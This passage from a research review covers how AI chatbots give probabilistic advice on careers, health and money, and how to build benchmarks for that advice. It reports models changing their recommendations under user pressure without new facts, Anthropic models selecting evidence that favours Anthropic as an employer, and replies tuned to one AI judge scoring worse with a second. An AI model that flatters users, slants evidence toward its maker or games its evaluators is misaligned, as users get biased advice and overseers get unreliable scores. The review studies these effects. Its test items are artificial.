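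Sometimes a user's question rests on a false assumption, and an accurate number would not help. For example, a patient may ask about the chance of success of a treatment they don't need. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects more than 1,100 questions from an online forum in which the patient had assumed something false and a doctor had steered them to a better question. Patients can also use a chatbot to prepare to ask someone else for the missing figures. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study, one patient with gum disease used a model's suggestions to prepare three questions for the clinic, on crown materials, chewing after the procedure, and discolouration.

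### Work: tests of tone and evidence

Careers made up about a quarter of the guidance conversations that Anthropic counted, but little research on career advice has looked at probabilities. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) wrote 100 questions about major decisions, 20 of them about quitting a job and the rest about break-ups, having children, moving and large investments. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are all old models now.

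In one experiment, models answered on a scale from "yes" to "no", with "need more information" in the middle, and then the user pushed back. In one example, the user asks, "Should I quit my job to protect my health?" The model first chooses "need more information", noting that leaving without a plan could add stress. It changes its answer to "yes" when told that most experts give a different answer, although the user has added no facts about their health, savings or chance of finding other work. o4-mini mostly kept its answers, but when users said they didn't want to go ahead and asked for agreement, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek moved towards "no" more than 70% of the time.

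In another experiment, the five models replied freely and GPT-4o judged how safe each reply was. All five scored 100% on quitting a job. Much of that is explained by the scoring, which counted replies as safe if they asked open questions, offered several ways of looking at the problem or gave neutral information, and as unsafe if they presented one course of action as the only correct one. A reply could earn full marks without mentioning the chance of finding another job. Claude scored only 75% on investments, partly because it argued against clearly unsound plans. Many users would call that good advice.

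The number of questions a model asks is a better sign of whether it is looking for missing facts. DeepSeek asked six or more in 61% of its replies and o4-mini in 51%, while GPT-4o asked none in 42%. Models also tended to ask more when the right choice was less obvious. But "How do you feel about your job?" and "How many months could you manage without pay?" count equally, though only the second helps to set a decision threshold.

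*Value Leakage* (July 2026) examined the evidence models select when a user facing a career decision asks only for research papers on which features of a job matter, with short summaries. The papers chosen by the Anthropic models tested, including Claude Fable 5, substantially favoured Anthropic as an employer. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini leaned slightly the other way.

The bias can enter through summaries that are each defensible. A 2001 paper by Wrzesniewski and Dutton describes *job crafting*, in which employees reshape their own roles. A model might summarise it by pointing out that either job could become more interesting, or by pointing out that job crafting might not help in the new role. The study's judge scored a summary of the second kind as strongly in favour of staying. The reply contains no estimate or recommendation, so the user has nothing obvious to dispute.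 Few people will have a job offer from an AI company, but the result is a reason to ask for the best evidence on each side separately.

Other recent work on careers tests different skills. *DrawOffer* (2026) tests whether a system keeps track of 102 fictional job-seekers' abilities and unresolved problems over time. *On Reasoning Behind Next Occupation Recommendation* (2026) predicts a person's next occupation from their career history, which shows what similar people tend to do but not whether the move turned out well. In one item from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a teacher retiring after 34 years is grieving for the job. The teacher has already decided to retire, so a model that responds with calculations has misread the question.

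The career scenarios in Zhang and colleagues' study of framing included odds, but the prompts supplied them. In the simulated conversations about stable or independent work, the models' own leanings shaped the advice, and nobody checked any forecasts. So these studies don't show how accurately a model estimates the chance that a job move will work out. The closest evidence is Renda and colleagues' result for pay, the weakest of their three subjects.

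### How the three domains compare

| Domain | Study | Did the model have to state a chance? | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Choukhmane and colleagues | No | Results of following the advice under realistic odds |
| Money | *One Size Fits None* | No | Which client traits decided the portfolio |
| Health | Avnat and colleagues | No | Agreement with doctors, and estimated years of life gained |
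| Health | Jiang and colleagues | No, though some answers gave figures | Raters' judgement of safety, including bad figures |
| Work | Cahyono and Subramanian | No | Type of reply, and whether pressure changed the answer |
| Work | *Value Leakage* | No | Which employer the selected evidence favoured |

The evidence is strongest for money because researchers can simulate a lifetime with known odds of job loss and market falls and see whether the advice leaves people better off. Health has good data on risk, and a few studies have begun to check figures, but most still measure agreement with doctors or guidelines. For work, the researchers judged how the advice was given and whether it was neutral, but did not measure whether following it would help.

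That difference gives users less reason to trust a confident answer about a job than one about an investment, though it doesn't show that chatbots give worse advice about jobs. Someone thinking of quitting can ask how many out of 100 people with similar skills and experience find comparable pay within six months, and check the answer against official statistics or a few real cases.

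## How to test the quality of probabilistic advice

Suppose the person with the start-up offer gives a chatbot all three chances and asks which job pays more on average. The chatbot replies, "You have about a 30% chance of a big payout, so take the job, but make sure you have some savings first." The recommendation is right because moving has the higher expected value, but the three chances multiply to 9%. A test that scores only the recommendation would miss this mistake.

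### One reply, five scores

| Way of scoring | Result for this reply | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed answer key | Chance wrong, recommendation right | Errors in combining, updating and comparing chances | Questions whose numbers nobody knows |
| Agreement with itself | 30% for the payout conflicts with the chatbot's own figures for the three steps | Contradictions, without any key | Answers that are wrong but consistent |
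| Regret under stated stakes | Zero, because 30% and 9% are both above the 6.7% break-even chance | Errors that cost the user something | Errors that happen not to change this decision |
| Simulated consequences | Good here, poor for offers that break even between 9% and 30% | Harm that builds up over many decisions | Anything the simulation leaves out |
| Rubric or human ratings | Probably good, because the reply is clear and mentions savings | Poor explanations, missing facts, bad tone | Wrong numbers that raters don't check |

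If a model's direct answer is far from the figure calculated from its component estimates, at least one of the two must be far from the truth because, as Potash points out, the gap between them can't exceed the sum of their errors. A small gap proves much less, since a chatbot that answers 50% to every question has no gap (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5).

Regret measures how much a mistake matters. Advising this person to stay costs them 21,000 on average. Sun and colleagues divide regret by the largest possible loss, which is 840,000 here, so the bad advice scores only 0.025. Grading against an answer key would just count it as wrong. Regret is the better guide to harm, but a poor adviser can look good on a test full of close decisions. Sun and colleagues also warn that regret depends on the chances and costs in a test, so figures from different tests aren't comparable.

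Simulation can remove luck from a comparison between a chatbot's advice and the optimal plan. Choukhmane and colleagues ran both through the same job losses and market returns, so any difference in outcomes comes from the choices. The result still depends on the researchers' assumptions about what people want from their money.

### What raters can and can't judge

Rubrics can score things that have no single right answer. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) had nine models act as doctors in 7,097 conversations with 366 simulated patients. Each patient had a hidden medical record and a changing mood, and decided what to reveal at each turn, so a model had to ask good questions to learn the facts. AI judges scored the conversations from 1 to 4 on 105 dimensions, such as test selection and medication safety. The scale has no midpoint, so the judges had to decide whether the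 behaviour was competent. GPT-5 averaged only 60–70% of the available marks on core medical skills, and all nine models did poorly at listing possible diagnoses.

All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and the judges came from the Gemini 2.5 family, which was also tested. The framework lets experts score a sample of conversations as a check, which matters because AI judges can agree with people much less than people agree with each other. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* uses a *deletion test*, in which a rater ignores every purely comforting sentence and judges whether a complete answer remains. Two outside raters agreed closely with the researchers (0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only moderately with two AI judges (0.49).

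Raters' judgements also depend on what they are asked. In Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, people with experience of giving advice ranked replies by what the advice-seeker would want now and by what would help more in the long run. They thought a model trained to vary its approach would help more in the long run than the original model, but that seekers would like the two about equally. They also saw more potential for harm in the trained model's replies.

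Training a model to score well with a judge can make that judge's scores less reliable. Kumar and colleagues had one AI judge pick the best of 64 replies, then had a second judge score the same picks. The second judge's scores showed only 56% of the improvement in quality that the first judge's scores had shown. A company that trains on its own rubric should therefore test with a different judge, and preferably with people.

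None of these rubrics checks whether a stated chance is correct. The reply with the 30% estimate would pass the deletion test, because "take the job" and "have some savings" remain after the comforting words are removed. Adding the line "the payout chance is between 8% and 10%" to the rubric would catch the error.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Helzner (July 2026) argues in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that answer keys and realised outcomes are both poor measures of decision quality. A key of correct choices is often impractical to build. To make one for a test about which insurance claims to investigate, Helzner would have had to ask experts what they would choose, which is expensive and gives a key that depends on the experts consulted. Outcomes are easier to collect, but they reflect luck as well as the quality of the decision.

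Judging advice by each person's outcome can be badly misleading. In the job offer case, the advice to move would look wrong 91% of the time, and "stay" would look excellent. Averaging the money over many people would eventually give the right answer, but payouts vary so much that it would take about 600 movers to distinguish the average gain of 21,000 from chance (two standard errors).

The argument is weaker against an answer key that a researcher computes from stated odds and a stated preference, because no expert has to choose the answer. Outcomes are also useful for checking probabilities across many cases. A common score is the average squared gap between the stated chance and what happened, counting a payout as 1 and no payout as 0, so lower is better. If the true chance is 9%, an adviser who says 9% averages 0.082 and one who says 30% averages 0.126. A thousand cases would show which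 adviser was right, though a single payout would not.

Helzner's alternative is to test whether choices respond to probabilities and values as expected utility requires. The value of each option is its expected utility, worked out from the chooser's own probabilities and utilities, and

chance of choosing an option = e^(α × its value) ÷ the sum of e^(α × value) over all the options

The number α measures sensitivity. At α = 0 the chooser picks at random, and as α grows it picks the best option more often. In the job offer example, the worst outcome (300,000) has a value of 0 and the best (1,200,000) a value of 1, with value rising linearly in between. Staying is then worth 0.067 and moving 0.09. An adviser with α = 20 recommends moving 61% of the time, and one with α = 100 does so 91% of the time.

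Helzner fitted this model to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old, on insurance claims and on bets about the contents of urns. The experiment varied *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. On the urn bets, GPT-4o's estimated α fell from 110 to 52 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. Claude showed no clear trend on either task. But on the insurance task, the test could reliably detect only falls of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, and GPT-4o's fall there was about 25. Claude may therefore have had the same weakness as GPT-4o, in a test too small to show it. Anyone who reports that wording or pressure does not affect a model should calculate the smallest effect the test could have found.

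α has two serious gaps as a measure of advice. Choices alone rarely separate beliefs from preferences, so an adviser that recommends staying may think a payout unlikely or may dislike risk. A model can also score well by faithfully following its own beliefs and values, even when its beliefs are wrong or its values aren't the user's. Helzner claims only that α compares choosers within one test design. To test advice, researchers would have to ask the model for its probability estimate as well as its recommendation, and give it the user's preferences to apply.

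### Seven versions of one job offer

A researcher can test most of the skills in this reference with one scenario by changing one thing at a time. The plain version gives the two salaries, the value of the options and the three chances. It also says that the user can afford the loss and wants whichever job pays more on average. Without that last statement, the question would have no single answer.

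| Version | What changes | What a good adviser does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Gives 9%, compares 381,000 with 360,000, recommends moving | Chance and recommendation separately |
| Disguised | A band chooses between a fee of 36,000 and a fee of 30,000 plus a 90,000 bonus that depends on three events | Gives 9%, compares 38,100 with 36,000, recommends the bonus deal | Fall in accuracy from the plain version |
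| Two wordings | "A 9% chance that the options pay" or "a 91% chance that they are worthless", with the same amounts | Gives the same recommendation for both | Share of pairs that differ, compared with the noise floor |
| Larger salary gap | The present job pays 400,000, so break-even is 11.1% | Recommends staying | Credit only if the plain version is also right |
| Number withheld | No chance of still working there at the sale | Names the missing chance and says that moving pays if it is above about 44% | Credit for each part, none for an invented figure stated as fact |
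| Irrelevant fact | "62% of the staff cycle to work" | Ignores it | Change in the chance or recommendation beyond noise |
| Casual message | "got a startup offer, 75k a year vs 90k now, but 900k in options if they get bought. do i go for it??" | Says that the bet needs better than a 1 in 15 chance, asks for or estimates the chance, asks about savings | Checklist, including the numbers |

The irrelevant fact is a percentage because a model might wrongly multiply by it, which would turn 9% into 5.6% and reverse the recommendation. An irrelevant fact without a number would test very little. The two wordings must give both amounts, so that they differ only in how they describe the odds. The disguised version should be no harder than the plain one.

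The item that withholds a number should be paired with one in which the missing number doesn't matter. If the chance of a sale were 10%, the payout chance could be at most 5%, which is below break-even whatever the missing chance of still working there. A good adviser would recommend staying without asking for that number. Together, the two items distinguish models that recognize when missing information matters from models that always ask for more.

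For the casual message, the test should let the conversation continue and have a scripted user supply the numbers if the adviser asks. A test that stops at the first reply would give no credit to a model that asked. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, scripted clients had given a wrong answer about their tolerance for risk and corrected it when asked. One clarifying question cut the swing this error caused in the recommended share of stocks from 33.5 percentage points to 1.9, and the models still responded when a client confirmed a real change.

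### The adviser that always says "uncertain"

A model that always answers "uncertain" would get a perfect score on tests of consistency alone, because neither the wording nor the irrelevant fact would change its answer. A model that always says "move" would also get a perfect score, and it would get the plain version right.

Nearly all the changed recommendations that Zhang and colleagues found involved the answer "uncertain". A company could therefore shrink its model's framing effect by training the model to commit to an answer less often, but users would get less help.

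The remedy is to pair every item whose answer should stay the same with one whose answer should change. For the job offer, the version with the larger salary gap is the second item. The margins are similar (21,000 in favour of moving, then 19,000 in favour of staying), so neither item is much easier than the other. An adviser that always says "move" or always says "stay" gets only one item right and earns no credit for the pair.

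An answer of "uncertain" should also lose points when the item supplies everything needed. A reasonable rule is to treat it as leaving the user in the present job, which costs 21,000 on average in the plain version and nothing in the version with the larger gap. When a missing number could change the answer, "uncertain" is correct as long as the adviser says what is missing.

### Separating a real change from noise

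A chatbot can give different answers to identical prompts, so one pair of replies is weak evidence of the effect of wording. If a model recommends moving 90% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A researcher who ran each wording once and found 18% disagreement would have found no more than identical prompts produce.

Running every version of a prompt several times shows how much the advice varies by chance. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that chance explained only a small part of their framing effect. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, repeating a prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model, while changing the client's answer about risk moved it by 24 to 35 points.

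Subtracting the noise floor from the disagreement rate can still understate the effect. If a model recommends moving in 90% of runs under one wording and 60% under the other, runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. Runs with the same wording disagree 18% of the time for the first and 48% for the second, an average of 33%. The excess is only 9 points, although the wording changed the advice for 30 users in every 100. When a recommendation has two possible values, the excess is always the square of the shift in how often each is recommended (0.3² = 0.09). Reporting the share of each recommendation under each wording, with the noise floor beside it, is therefore clearer.

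### Counting scenarios, not answers

Repeated runs can make a small test look large. Suppose a benchmark has 30 scenarios, each in eight versions, and runs each version ten times. If the 2,400 answers were independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. But a model that misunderstands share options will probably get many of the 80 answers to the start-up scenario wrong. If the answers within each scenario were all right or all wrong together, there would be only 30 independent results, and the standard error would be 7.3 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two figures.

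*Resampling by scenario* estimates the real margin of error. A program draws 30 scenarios at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and includes every answer to each scenario it draws. It recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and uses the spread of the scores to measure the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues did this 5,000 times with their 240 scenarios.

Once there are enough runs to measure the noise, new scenarios are usually worth more than extra runs. They also reduce the risk that the results depend on an unusual set of items. Helzner used the same 30 insurance claims at every temperature and acknowledges that the results may not hold for a different 30. Similarly, testing a model on many versions of one start-up offer would show how it handles that offer, but not whether it can advise someone about a pension or a knee operation.

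### Right once and right every time

Asking several versions of each question also shows whether a model's success depends on the wording. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question. From those runs they calculated how often a single try is right and how often a model would get all 16 tries at a family right, four per variant. The last column below shows what the 16-try figure would be if every try had the same independent chance of success.

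| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 6% |

Small differences on a single try become large over repeated tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16. The actual figures are well above the last column because errors cluster on particular questions. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

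Rerunning one question would find the second kind of error but not always the first. When one of the 12 best models failed any variant in a family, it failed only one of the four in 61% to 85% of cases, depending on the model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Testing only one wording of the job offer could therefore miss a serious weakness or make an unlucky wording look like one.

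These figures don't show how reliable models' advice is. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They had planned a category for probabilistic reasoning, but none of its questions passed the checks for ambiguity and for whether people could solve them. People got 90.8% of the main questions right on one attempt without tools, and nobody measured how often a person would get 16 right.

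The single-try figure is the chance that someone who asks once gets a good answer. The stricter figure matters more to a company that answers the same kind of question for thousands of people in thousands of wordings. Both depend on the settings. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right on 97.5% of the mathematical and rule-following families at high reasoning effort and 55.1% at low effort. Advice tests should therefore report the mode tested and include the fast mode that many people use.

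### Keeping the answers out of training data

Models' training data includes the famous puzzles, and it can come to include a published benchmark too. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 8% of wrong answers came from a model that didn't use the changed detail in a question and instead solved the well-known version or accepted a false premise. They published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. The published questions rank the models almost exactly as the full set does, so outsiders can examine the test without seeing most of the answers.

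Tests of numerical advice can also guard against memorisation, because a program can write new items and compute their answers. It can draw new salaries and chances for the job offer each time, so having memorised "9%" and "381,000" doesn't help a model. Potash took a similar precaution, replacing every name in claims based on real facts with an invented one. A model could still learn the puzzle's structure, so some scenarios should also stay private.

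New numbers also need checking, because random draws will sometimes put the payout chance almost exactly at break-even. Either recommendation is fine there, so marking one wrong doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

### What no existing benchmark has

Each of these tests has part of what a benchmark of advice on jobs, health and money would need. Choukhmane and colleagues used messages from real people and realistic odds, but didn't ask the model for a chance. Sun and colleagues scored chances and choices exactly, on data they had generated. Fajardo and colleagues made models ask for hidden facts, but scored the conversations without a known probability. A benchmark that combined these strengths would need

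- real messages, mostly without numbers, from people who face the decision;
- hidden facts about each person, including savings and what a loss would mean to them, which the adviser learns only by asking;
- a chance for each important event that researchers can check, from records that models have not seen in training;
- paired versions, repeated runs and enough separate scenarios in each subject;
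- a measure of what the person understood and chose after reading the advice.

The last item is expensive because it needs people, but it would catch advice that is correct yet misunderstood. The scores for jobs, health and money should stay separate because there is no agreed way to compare the value of a year of life with that of a year's salary.

Probabilities are easiest to check in health, where large records link symptoms and test results to later illness. They are hardest to check for job decisions, because people who accept start-up offers differ from those who decline, so their results don't show what would happen to a particular person who accepted. A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by asking about events that hardly depend on the user's choice, such as whether the start-up is sold within four years. But the tested models would be out of use by then, and if the benchmark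 used past sales instead, the outcomes may already be in the training data. Events that resolve within months, such as whether a job application leads to an offer, would give results while the models are still in use.
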